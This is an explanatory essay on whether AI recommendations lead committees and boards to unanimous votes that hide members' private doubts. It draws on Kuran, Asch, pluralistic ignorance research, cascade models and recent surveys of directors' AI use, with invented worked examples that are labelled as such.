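# Does AI-Backed Consensus Suppress Private Doubts in Group Decisions?

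## How a group can appear to agree when its members do not

Most people give a unanimous decision by a committee, board or panel more weight than a split one, but they are right to do so only when members vote as they think. Psychologists have studied the difference between what people think and what they say in groups since the 1930s, and economists took up the subject later. The problem has a new form now that many groups consult an AI system's output when making decisions. When every member agrees with that output, they may have found it convincing, never checked it, or kept their objections to themselves.

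### A constructed example

In an invented case, an AI system at a bank reads a loan application and recommends approval. A committee of five sees the recommendation and votes 5 to 0 in favour. If the members could answer without their colleagues ever seeing their answers, only two would favour approval. Yet each member believes that four of the five favour it, so each of the three who doubt it thinks they are the only doubter. The same two members, and no others, would have favoured approval if the bank had never run the AI.

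What a member thinks when nobody else in the group can see the answer is that member's *private judgement*. What the member says or votes in front of the group is the *public statement*. Three quantities then describe the committee:

- The change in private judgement caused by the AI. In the example it is zero, because the same two members favour approval with the recommendation and without it.
- The gap between private judgement and public statement. Three members of the five voted for a loan they privately opposed.
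- The gap between estimated and actual private support. Members put support at 80%, and it is 40%.

The minutes of the meeting contain none of these. An auditor reading the minutes would count five human judgements supporting the machine's recommendation, when there were two. The auditor also could not rule out more innocent explanations, because the same vote can arise in at least four ways.

| Origin of the 5 to 0 vote | Would favour approval without the AI | Favour it in private with the AI | Members whose vote and private judgement differ |
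|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere agreement | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Failure to check | nobody has formed a view | 5, on the AI's word alone | 0 |
| Hidden doubts (the example) | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A private poll after the meeting would separate the last row from the others, but not the first three from one another. Telling persuasion from failure to check requires other evidence, such as whether members still agree when the AI is plainly wrong. Even in the last row, the three doubters might have voted the same way on a proposal from the chair, so attributing their votes to the AI requires knowing how a similar committee votes without it.

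### Names for the gaps

*Preference falsification* is publicly stating a view that differs from one's private judgement because of perceived social pressure. The three doubters did this if such pressure led them to vote yes. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 and models it as a trade-off between reputation and the discomfort of misrepresenting oneself. He distinguishes it from self-censorship, in which a member stays silent rather than expressing a false view. A doubter who votes yes in exchange for a colleague's support on the next item also hides a preference, but this is not preference falsification because social pressure plays no part.

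*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most other members privately think. Silence can be enough to produce it. In a well-known study of campus drinking, Prentice and Miller found that students were on average less comfortable with drinking habits than they believed their peers to be. The study compared students' private judgements with their beliefs about others, and did not examine what they said to each other. On the loan committee, hiding doubts and misjudging others' views reinforce each other. Every public yes gives the remaining doubters another reason to think they are alone, and that belief makes them more likely to say yes too.

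The 5 to 0 vote is then a *false consensus*, here meaning apparent agreement that members' private judgements do not support. This is different from the "false consensus effect", which Ross, Greene and House described in 1977 and which is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. The loan committee's two supporters show this effect, because they think 80% of the committee is on their side when 40% is. The three doubters underestimate how many members share their view. Each thinks they are the only doubter, when doubters make up 60% of the committee.

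*Groupthink* and the *Abilene paradox* also come up often in discussions of bad group decisions. In groupthink, members of a close-knit group read each other's wishes correctly, talk themselves out of their own reservations and generally feel good about the result, so a private poll would find little disagreement. The Abilene paradox, which is closer to the loan example, is a collective act that most or all members privately oppose. The management scholar Jerry Harvey named it in 1974 after a family who drove some 50 miles through the Texas heat to a bad dinner in Abilene and discovered on their return that none of them had wanted to go. Pluralistic ignorance is the mistaken belief that can lead to such an act, and it can also exist in a group that never decides anything.

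*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons a doubter might go along with a group. *Normative influence* is "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another". In a committee, this means going along to avoid the discomfort or social consequences of disagreeing, which can leave members voting against their private judgement. *Informational influence* means going along because one takes others' answers as evidence of what is true. This changes the private judgement itself, so the vote is sincere even if it is mistaken. When members speak in turn and each reasonably relies on those before, the result can be an information cascade, in which later votes add no new information. Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction by varying whether others could see who had answered, and noted that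 the two influences commonly occur together.

An AI recommendation fits the second category easily, since it is evidence, good or bad. It fits the first less easily, because a program does not disapprove of a member who rejects its advice. Any social penalty would come mainly from people, such as the chair who commissioned the system, colleagues who have already endorsed its output, or whoever reviews the file if the loan defaults.

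### Asch's line experiments

The classic evidence that people will say in public what they can see is false comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes groups of seven to nine male students who looked at a line on a card and called out, in seating order, which of three other lines had the same length. All but one of them were working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 trials, these confederates gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was 0.75 to 1.75 inches too long or too short. The one real subject heard nearly all of them answer before his turn.

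On those 12 trials, 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. The task was easy. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports that 35 of 37 other students made no mistakes when they wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's. The subjects who faced a majority varied widely. About a quarter (24%) never followed it, 27% followed it on eight or more trials, and the rest fell in between. Asch stressed that nearly two thirds of all answers under pressure were still correct, which popular accounts of the experiment tend to omit.

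Subjects made more errors as the number of opponents rose to three, but adding more opponents changed the rate little. They erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate was 35.1% against four, the number a lone doubter faces on a committee of five, and 31.2% against fifteen.

Unanimity mattered far more. When Asch gave the subject one partner who answered truthfully, errors fell to a quarter of their level under a unanimous majority. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's choice, which suggests that much of the benefit came from seeing someone disagree with the majority. In another series, the partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority, and the subjects' errors rose to about the rate of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the partner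 instead left the room, claiming an appointment with the dean.

Asch measured public statements. His evidence of private judgement was only indirect, and came from the students who judged alone, interviews after each session, and one small variation. In that variation, 14 subjects arrived "late" and wrote their answers down while the majority went on speaking aloud. They erred 12.5% of the time, about a third of the usual rate. Taken at face value, this result means that most of the errors in the main experiment came from having to speak in front of the group. But 14 subjects were too few for Asch to establish the difference statistically, and all but one of them assumed that he would compare their sheets with the spoken answers, so what they wrote was not fully private.

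Asch's interviews point to both kinds of influence. Some subjects yielded in judgement. One man who made ten errors still saw the lines correctly but explained, "I thought they were probably right, nothing more". Others yielded only in action. They knew what they saw but hid it so as not to stand out, which is preference falsification. The two can be hard to separate, even in the subject Asch presented as a classic example of yielding in action. That man said he had gone along partly because he thought he was probably wrong and partly because he "didn't want particularly to make a fool" of himself. Asch also found that everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be careful with any study that relies on members' later accounts of why they agreed.

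Asch did not systematically measure what participants believed about the others in their group. But many of those who went along with the majority did so even though they suspected that the rest were "sheep" following the first man to answer. A doubter can therefore go along with a majority without believing that its members are sincere.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a loan committee. The subjects were students who judged a plain fact, had nothing to lose by a wrong answer and could not discuss it. A lending decision requires a forecast about which informed people differ, and Deutsch and Gerard expected people who are unsure of their own judgement to be more open to both kinds of influence. An AI system counts as one voice, and a single opponent had little effect on Asch's subjects. Experiments with peers cannot show whether committee members treat the system as another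 colleague, an expert or a measuring instrument.

### Where AI output enters the meeting

A group can receive AI output before a discussion, as a recommendation or an analysis. It can also receive a summary, which shapes what members know before they form any view. An AI can also take part in the discussion, or act as an *AI facilitator*, a system that runs or steers the discussion without a vote.

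Company boards already offer examples of most of these, and *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes many of them. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to plan agendas and do analysis before high-level meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, gave an AI board member called SKAI a vote in 2025. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job and is close to facilitation. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ says the main uses for now are summarising board papers and tidying up minutes.

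The same reporting gives reasons to expect both more and less dissent. At one company, a director asks the AI to argue against every deal so that no one in the meeting has to play devil's advocate. McEnteggart, however, sees it as an advantage that AI "can call out a director who seems to be deciding against the facts". A director with a well-founded doubt that is hard to put into numbers might find that less welcome. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers warns that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand.

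Estimates of how common AI use is on boards depend heavily on who is surveyed. *AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies by the Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member. In it, 82% had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025, and 54% said their company had no policy on such use. *Mission-driven boards lag on AI oversight, survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports much lower use in a Diligent Institute survey of 230 respondents from nonprofit and public-sector organisations. Of these, 52% said their board does not use AI for risk oversight or strategic decisions, and 14% reported regular use.

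Formal adoption is lower than personal use. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance in March and April 2026. Among the public companies, 47% did not expressly support AI in board and committee work and only 8% offered company-sanctioned tools for it, according to MFDF's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards' Use of AI* (2026). The most likely explanation for the gap between these figures and the 82% is that many directors use AI on their own initiative. Colleagues may then hear an opinion in the meeting without knowing that AI helped form it, and two directors who consulted similar models may seem to have reached their views independently.

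PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, asked them to pick up to three AI risks that most concerned them, and 35% chose over-reliance on AI outputs that weakens human judgement. These surveys record uses of AI and concerns about it, but they did not compare directors' private judgements of a particular decision with their votes, or with what they believed their colleagues thought.

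### Four views

There are four main views of how AI backing affects agreement in a group. The first is that it makes members hide their doubts, because others may think less of them for objecting or because each member assumes that the others are convinced. The second is that members follow AI because they believe it, so their votes match their private judgements even when nobody has checked the output. The third is that AI makes dissent easier, by raising objections that no member wants to raise or by giving a lone doubter an ally, like the partner in Asch's conformity experiments. The fourth is that members voice or withhold doubts according to what they stand to gain or lose, whether or not AI is involved.

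## The view that AI backing makes members hide their doubts

According to this view, an AI recommendation can produce a unanimous vote without changing anyone's mind. The view rests on an economic model of why people misstate their opinions and almost a century of studies of groups that misjudged what their own members thought. The model and the studies both concern pressure from other people, so the claim that AI adds to it is largely an inference.

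### What a doubter weighs

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Timur Kuran assumes that people deciding what to say in public weigh the value of the outcome, the effect of the statement on their reputation, and the discomfort of misstating their view. Rasmusen's *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996) gives the example of a person whose ideal policy is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, but who would win the most approval by calling for 70. This person may say 30 if they care little about their reputation, or 70 if they don't expect to affect the outcome and care little about speaking truthfully. If all three considerations matter to them, they will probably say something in between.

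A committee member who privately opposes an AI-backed loan faces the same trade-off. In invented units, suppose the member values speaking honestly at 3.5 and stopping the loan at 10. An objection has a 10% chance of stopping the loan, so objecting is worth 4.5 in total. It also damages the member's reputation by 4 if nobody else has objected, and by 1 less for each colleague who has. The member therefore objects without waiting for anyone. If opposing an AI recommendation adds 1 to the damage, the damage from objecting alone rises to 5, and the member keeps quiet even though their opinion of the loan is the same. They would still object after one colleague had done so, because the damage would then be 4.

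Because reputation depends on other people, each statement depends on guesses about what others will say. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including people who were working for them. He left out the value of the outcome, since one person in a nation has almost no influence on it. Suppose that someone's private preference is x, on a scale from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). That person sides with the opposition when

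F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

S is the share of the population that the person expects to support the opposition. F is the reputational reward for siding with the opposition, and f is the reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows with the size of its camp. N is the satisfaction of speaking truthfully, which grows as the person's statement gets closer to their private preference.

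Public opinion is stable when it matches what people expect it to be, and it can be stable at more than one level. In one of Kuran's illustrations, the same private preferences produce no public opposition if people expect less than 50% of the population to join it, and 80% if they expect more. In another, a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition's programme, but nobody says so because nobody expects others to. Private opinion can therefore change a lot before public opinion changes at all. On a committee, doubts about an AI system could grow from one meeting to the next while every vote remained unanimous.

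Rasmusen objects that members of small groups know their speeches and votes may well decide the outcome, which gives a doubter on a committee a reason to speak that a citizen under a dictator lacks. This is a good objection, but it depends on doubters knowing roughly where their colleagues stand. On the loan committee described earlier, three of the five members had doubts and could have rejected the loan 3 to 2. Each expected to lose 4 to 1, so none saw any practical point in voting no.

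Rasmusen also points out that Kuran mentions informational influence but does not fully build it into the model. A member who stays silent because they trust others' judgement has no hidden doubt to reveal, so silence alone is not evidence for Kuran's model.

### A threshold example

Suppose nine members of a large board privately doubt an AI-backed proposal. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must object before that member will. The thresholds run from 0 to 8, with one member at each. The member with a threshold of 0 objects first, which prompts the member with a threshold of 1, and so on until all nine have objected.

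Now suppose that AI backing raises the lowest threshold from 0 to 1 and affects nobody else. Nobody speaks. Two members are each waiting for one other person to start, and the remaining seven are waiting for more than that. The result depends heavily on whose threshold changes:

| Effect of AI backing | Thresholds of the nine doubters | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
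| Raises the lowest from 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 |
| Raises the middle one from 4 to 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 |
| Raises the highest from 8 to 9 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 8 |

The members' private judgements are the same in every row. Their average threshold rises only from 4 to 4.1 in each of the last three rows, so a survey asking board members how willing they are to speak up might miss the change. In Kuran's model, the people with the strongest private views are the last to hide them. The member with the lowest threshold may therefore also have the most serious objection.

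This kind of silence is easy to break. If the chair asks any one of the nine for an opinion and gets an honest answer, the rest will speak up too. But the example is deliberately built so that a small change alters the outcome, like the imaginary crowd of 100 potential rioters that the sociologist Mark Granovetter used to make the same point in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). If two members had thresholds of 0, AI backing could silence one and the other would still start the objections. Outsiders cannot see the thresholds on a real board, so the example shows only that a small pressure on the right person can be enough to keep the others silent.

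A group can also lose its first objector because that person no longer takes part. If the member with a threshold of 0 leaves, the other eight stay silent, just as they would if AI backing had raised that member's threshold. Julio Ottino and Brian Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, warn of something similar at the top of companies. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been using a "CEO agent" to get answers that used to pass through several layers of staff. Those layers slowed the answers down, but they also included people who might challenge the premise of a question or remember that the company had tried the same thing three years earlier. Ottino and Uzzi call this resistance between ideas "cognitive friction" and distinguish it from the friction of scheduling and approvals, which they are happy for AI to remove.

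Ottino and Uzzi's article is a current and prominent warning that AI reduces dissent in organisations, but it is an opinion piece and does not measure dissent. Their concern is also slightly different from the view discussed here. They worry that leaders will stop meeting people who disagree, whereas this view holds that people who disagree are in the meeting and hide it. A private poll of the members would reveal hidden doubts, but not the objections of people who were never consulted.

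### Groups that misjudge themselves

The best evidence that people hide doubts because they misjudge each other comes from research on pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Dale Miller, 2023) describes an early example involving real votes. Daniel Katz found that most white fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to exclude them. Those who favoured admission were a majority but thought they were a minority. Katz's survey, which he published with Floyd Allport in 1931, is unusual because it covers private judgements, public votes and beliefs about others.

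Miller and Cathy McFarland produced the same kind of error in a laboratory. In *Pluralistic Ignorance* (1987), they describe giving small groups of students a deliberately incomprehensible article to read before a discussion. The students could go to the experimenter if they had serious trouble understanding it, but none did. Miller recounts that confused students who admitted they hadn't asked for fear of embarrassment thought the others hadn't asked because they understood the article. Their situation closely resembles that of board members who have just received a technical analysis from an AI system when the chair asks whether there are any questions.

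Miller offers two explanations for why people who hide their own feelings take how others appear at face value. One is that people experience their own embarrassment directly but not other people's, and so come to believe that they feel it more than others do. The other is the *illusion of transparency*, the tendency to overestimate how clearly one's feelings show. A confused student who thinks their own confusion shows sees calm faces and concludes that nobody else is struggling.

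The illusion also affects people who try to express a doubt tactfully. Miller cites research in which managers overestimated how clearly they had given negative feedback, but not positive feedback. A director who asks a polite question about an AI system's assumptions may likewise believe they have objected, when their colleagues heard only a request for information. The minutes would then record no dissent, and the director would conclude that the others had understood the objection and rejected it.

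Deborah Prentice and Miller measured the size of such a misjudgement in the drinking study mentioned earlier, *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). They asked 132 Princeton undergraduates to rate, on a scale from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable the average student was. On average, the students rated their own comfort at 5.3 and the average student's at 7.0. When the researchers followed another group over a semester, the men's private attitudes moved towards the level of comfort they had wrongly attributed to their peers, while the women's did not. Such a shift would complicate any attempt to detect hidden doubts on a committee. If members come to believe what they have been pretending to believe, they will agree sincerely when polled months later, even though their agreement began as a misunderstanding.

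The study closest to the boardroom is *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards and Firms' Strategic Persistence in Response to Low Firm Performance* (2005). James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors (board members who are not part of the company's management) on 228 boards of medium-sized US companies. The directors tended to underestimate how many of their fellow directors shared their concerns about the company's strategy. Where they did, they were less likely to raise those concerns in meetings, and poorly performing companies were more likely to keep their existing strategy. The survey covered directors' estimates of their colleagues' concerns, their willingness to speak up and changes in company strategy, but the researchers relied on directors' own accounts and did not assign boards to conditions. Directors who misjudge their colleagues may also be quieter for some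 other reason, such as having little time for the job.

A field experiment gives better evidence that false beliefs about others make people hold back. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott studied married men aged 18 to 35 in Saudi Arabia. In a national survey of about 1,500 such men, 82% privately supported women working outside the home, and 92% underestimated how many others did. In the experiment, men who learned the true level of support were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. The researchers measured private judgements, beliefs about others and behaviour, but not what men said in front of a group.

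Doubters may also put pressure on each other. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy, 2009) describes a wine tasting in which participants saw others rate one sample above another, although both came from the same bottle. Participants who went along with these ratings criticised a lone dissenting taster in public, but those who gave their opinion of that taster in private were more favourable. The researchers found the same pattern of public criticism when people evaluated an academic text. In a further experiment, observers judged people who criticised a deviant to be more sincere than people who merely conformed, so conformers might benefit from criticising dissenters. These results suggest that a committee can punish dissent even if none of its members believes in the position they are defending.

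*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a philosophical paper, raises a difficulty for all these accounts. Members who know they are hiding something have a reason to suspect others of doing the same. The author imagines a cruel dictator with 30 advisers, all of whom praise the dictator's latest policy. Each adviser knows the others would praise it whatever they thought, so the praise is no evidence of what they think. Students risk much less by speaking up in a classroom where nobody asks a question, so their silence is better evidence that they understand. But the author argues that even there, a student who is pretending to understand should suspend judgement about whether the others understand.

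This is a reasonable standard, although people in the experiments did not meet it. The author acknowledges that meeting it would not be enough to make doubters speak, because a student who is unsure what others think may still keep quiet. Committee members can likewise hide their doubts without any false belief about their colleagues, because uncertainty is enough to make objecting feel risky. A private poll would reveal these hidden doubts, but a study that measured only mistaken estimates of others' views would miss them.

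### Three ways AI could add to the pressure

The main objection to applying these studies to AI is that they all concern human norms, and a machine cannot ostracise anyone. Some people may feel uncomfortable contradicting an AI system even when alone, but the rewards and punishments in Kuran's model come from other people. AI backing can therefore make members hide their doubts through reputation only if it changes what they expect from one another. It could do so by making an objection look worse, colleagues seem better informed, or the majority seem larger.

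Because an AI recommendation seems objective, objecting to it could look worse than disagreeing with a colleague's hunch. A member who disputes a score calculated from thousands of past loans can seem ignorant, biased or self-interested. The wine-tasting experiment suggests that colleagues might punish the objector even if they had doubts of their own. A colleague who wants to hide such doubts could ask the objector, in front of everyone, why they trust their own judgment over the data.

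The evidence shows that people say different things when others are watching, which supports the human part of this argument. It does not show that colleagues think less of someone for rejecting an AI system's advice than for rejecting the same advice from a consultant. The opposite is also possible, because rejecting a consultant's report may offend the consultant, while rejecting an AI system's output offends nobody in the room until someone has endorsed it. If the chair chose and praised the system, the social risk of objecting may come more from the chair than from the AI.

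Fluent AI output could mislead members about how much their colleagues understand. A well-written summary with headings and a confident conclusion looks easy to follow, so a member who cannot follow it may assume they are at fault. Nobody asks a question, and each member takes the silence as a sign that the others understand. This argument extends Miller and McFarland's experiment, in which students made the same inference about a text that none of them could understand.

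The extension may fail, though, because their text was obviously hard. Members can't hide confusion they haven't noticed, and fluent writing may keep them from noticing it. Someone who reads a smooth summary and believes they understand it has no doubt to hide, even though they have failed to check it. Members are therefore most likely to hide doubts about fluent writing when they know enough to see a gap in the analysis but not enough to be sure it matters.

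The recommendation could also look like an extra vote. Members often see it before anyone has spoken, so the first doubter already has one opinion against them. If people responded to an AI system as Asch's subjects responded to a person, an AI system that joined one or two colleagues against a doubter would raise the error rate by 10 to 18 percentage points, but one that joined three would raise it by only about 3. The extra vote would therefore matter most on small panels and early in a discussion.

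Asch's experiments give no reason to treat a machine as a person, as this calculation does. His subjects disagreed with people who seemed to have looked at the lines for themselves. If committee members regard the AI system as a tool that someone else is using, they may count its output and that person's support as one opinion. They may give the output more weight than a single colleague's opinion if they think it draws on more evidence, but then it may be persuading them rather than making them hide their doubts.

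The three mechanisms call for different remedies. If a doubter wrongly believes that everyone else has understood and agreed, learning how many members privately agree should help, as similar information did for the Saudi men. This would do less for a doubter who already knows that colleagues share the doubt but expects the chair to hold an objection against them. That member needs protection from the chair or a way to object anonymously.

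### Strict and loose groups

The price of disagreement varies from one group to another. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model how this affects the life of a misperception. They compare "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and little tolerance for deviance, with "loose" cultures, which have flexible norms. Each simulated person can support a new norm publicly (x = 1), support the old one (x = −1) or stay silent (x = 0). Silence has a utility of zero, and the utility of speaking is

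u = bx − c|x| + k₁yx + k₂zx

Here b is the practical benefit of the new norm and c is the disadvantage of expressing any opinion. y is the person's private attitude and z is their estimate of the average attitude, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight k₁ reflects how much people want to act on their own attitude, and k₂ reflects how much they want to fit in. In tight cultures k₁ is lower and k₂ is higher.

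With invented numbers, the formula can describe a committee member who moderately opposes an AI-backed proposal (y = −0.5) but thinks that colleagues strongly favour it (z = 0.8), with b = 0 and c = 0.2. In a loose group with k₁ = 0.8 and k₂ = 0.2, objecting yields 0.04 and supporting the proposal yields −0.44, so the member objects, though only just. In a tight group with k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.8, supporting it yields 0.34 and objecting yields −0.74, so the same member votes yes. The member's private judgement and belief about the others are the same in both groups.

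Gavrilets and colleagues then let attitudes and beliefs change over time in simulated populations of 10,000. The gap between what people privately thought and what they believed others thought peaked sooner and higher in loose cultures, and developed more slowly but lasted longer in tight ones. The gap could arise even when everyone spoke honestly, because private attitudes changed faster than beliefs about other people. Preference falsification declined steadily and could be very low while the gap was still large. Committee members who vote sincerely might therefore still not know what their colleagues think.

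Pluralistic ignorance and preference falsification eventually disappeared from the simulations, but this may take too long to help a committee. People in the model have one chance to act and revise their views at each step, and substantial misperceptions remained for hundreds of steps. If each monthly meeting counted as one step, 500 steps would take more than 40 years.

The researchers chose the relationship between cultural tightness and the model's weights on theoretical grounds, without fitting it to data from different countries. They also modelled large populations adopting social norms, whereas a committee has a handful of members who decide one case after another. Finally, they left out the distortion that occurs when gatekeepers or algorithms amplify some opinions and muffle others. An AI system that summarised a committee's discussion could cause this distortion by omitting a hesitant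 objection that members would otherwise have remembered.

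## The view that members follow AI because they believe it

According to this view, most members who vote for an AI recommendation also favour it in private, because it persuaded them or because they did not check it. The group may still make a worse decision than it could, because members who sincerely defer to the AI have little reason to tell each other what they know.

The argument relies on a distinction between a member's private judgement and the evidence behind it, which economists call a *private signal*. Suppose a member of the loan committee notices that the applicant's largest customer is in financial trouble, which on its own would lead the member to vote no. The member then learns that an AI system with a good record recommends approval, concludes that the system is more likely to be right, and votes yes. The vote is sincere, but the other members never hear about the customer.

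### How people come to ignore their own evidence

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at a second journal who hears of the rejection and can't judge the paper perfectly should lean towards rejecting it too. A referee at a third journal who hears of both rejections has even more reason to reject it, although the second rejection may have added little information to the first.

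In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt an option that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, which is greater than a half, and can see what earlier people chose but not their signals. By Bayes' rule, each independent signal in favour multiplies the odds that the option is good by p/(1 − p), and each signal against divides the odds by the same factor. If p is 0.6, the factor is 1.5. The calculations below use the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, so that we can add and subtract instead of multiplying and dividing. A signal that is right 60% of the time adds or subtracts 0.41, and log-odds of zero mean an even chance.

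The first person has only their own signal and follows it. If the second person's signal points the same way, they make the same choice. If it points the other way, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two people both adopt, and the third has an unfavourable signal. The third person knows that the first had a favourable signal, worth 0.41. The second either had a favourable signal too or had an unfavourable one and adopted because of the toss, so their choice is weaker evidence, worth 0.13. Together these outweigh the third person's own signal, so they adopt. They would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third's choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them, a pattern called an information cascade.

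Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. With p at 0.6, the first two people start a correct cascade 48% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. In the other 24% of cases they make opposite choices, and the third person starts afresh. In the long run, the probability of a correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

which comes to 63%. A long queue of people who would each be right 60% of the time on their own does only slightly better than one of them.

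Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar theory in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992). He imagines 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being better. Then 99 of them receive a signal favouring B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first person's, leaving only A's slight initial advantage, so the second person goes there too. Everyone else does the same, even though the group's combined evidence makes it almost certain that B is better.

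If the second diner had followed their own signal, the third would have learned from it and chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee calls this harm to the others a "herd externality", and it occurs even though the second diner has made the best choice for themselves and has not deceived anyone.

### When the AI recommendation comes first

Suppose an AI system that is right 75% of the time gives its recommendation before a committee votes on a loan. Each member has a private signal that is right 60% of the time, and the errors of the AI and the members are independent. Good and bad loans are equally common. The AI's recommendation shifts the log-odds by 1.10, and a member's signal shifts them by 0.41.

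A member whose signal contradicts the AI's recommendation is left with log-odds of 0.69, or odds of 2 to 1, that the recommendation is right. The member should therefore give the AI a 67% chance of being right and follow it. The next member learns nothing from this vote, because the first member would have voted the same way with either signal. Everyone therefore follows the AI, and the committee is right 75% of the time regardless of its size.

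If the members pooled their signals with the recommendation, they could sometimes correct it. On a committee of five, at least four signals would have to go against the AI. Four against and one in favour leave a net weight of three signals, or 1.22, just above the AI's 1.10. Four or more signals go against the AI 34% of the time when it is wrong and 9% of the time when it is right. The committee would then be right in 0.75 × 0.913 + 0.25 × 0.337 = 76.9% of cases.

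| How the group decides | Right with 5 members | Right with 15 members |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Members vote on their own signals, without the AI | 68.3% | 78.7% |
| The group pools the AI's recommendation and every signal | 76.9% | 83.1% |

When members sincerely defer to the AI, the committee of five loses about 2 percentage points and the committee of fifteen loses about 8. The loss grows because a larger group has more evidence to ignore. A committee of eleven or more would do better voting independently without the AI than following it.

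A committee preserves more of its members' evidence by recording each member's probability estimate than by taking a yes-or-no vote. Even in a private vote, every member would back the AI's recommendation, because they all really do favour it. Their confidence would still differ, and members should answer 67% if their signals contradicted the AI and 82% if their signals supported it. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a related result by the economist In Ho Lee, who found that behaviour generally converges on the right choice if people choose from a continuous range instead of between two options.

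The example also helps explain why a sensible organisation might accept this loss. Without the AI, fifteen members voting aloud in turn would probably fall into an ordinary cascade and be right about 63% of the time. Following the AI is clearly better than following whoever happens to vote first.

An AI that is only slightly more accurate than the members is more of a problem. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that people from the third position onwards do worse when the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's than when it is slightly less accurate. If the AI is right 61% of the time, every member follows it and the group is right 61% of the time. If the AI is right 59% of the time, the first member votes on their own signal, which gives later members something to learn from, and a long enough sequence of voters ends up right about 66% of the time. For the same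 reason, the group would learn more if its most accurate member went last.

A cascade is also fragile, because votes that simply follow an AI recommendation add no evidence to it. A specialist who is right 80% of the time has a signal worth 1.39, so they should vote against the AI even after fourteen colleagues have voted for it. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity enforced by sanctions, which becomes harder to break as more people join. In principle, this difference could distinguish deference from fear. If a new fact that outweighs the AI's recommendation emerges late in the meeting, members who were deferring should change their votes however large the majority is. But silence caused by fear can also end suddenly, as the earlier example of nine doubters showed, so a quick reversal would not rule fear out.

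The model's main weakness as an account of committees is that its members see each other's votes but do not hear each other's reasons. The member who knew about the troubled customer could have mentioned it and still voted yes. If members can see one another's signals, enough contrary evidence will eventually change the decision. A member who is simply deferring also has no reputational reason to keep quiet. The cascade therefore explains a loss of information only where members vote without much discussion, or where a member persuaded by the AI no longer thinks their own evidence is worth mentioning.

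### What people do in cascade experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known test of the theory in 1997. One urn held two light balls and one dark, the other held two dark and one light, and the experimenters chose an urn at random. Six players took turns privately looking at one ball drawn from it and then announcing which urn they thought it was. They earned money for a correct answer and had almost no social reason to agree with each other. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds in which the earlier draws made them possible, and some led players to choose the wrong urn.

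This supports the idea that people can agree against their own evidence without pressure from the group. The experimenters knew each player's private signal and public statement, but did not separately ask what players privately thought. Some of the apparent cascades may also have been less rational than they looked, because a player whose own ball matches the earlier guesses will make the same choice whether they follow the others or ignore them. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested which players were doing and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better than Bayes' rule did. Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, addressed the same problem by eliciting beliefs as well as choices, which helps separate players who would ignore any signal from those who merely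 happen to act alike.

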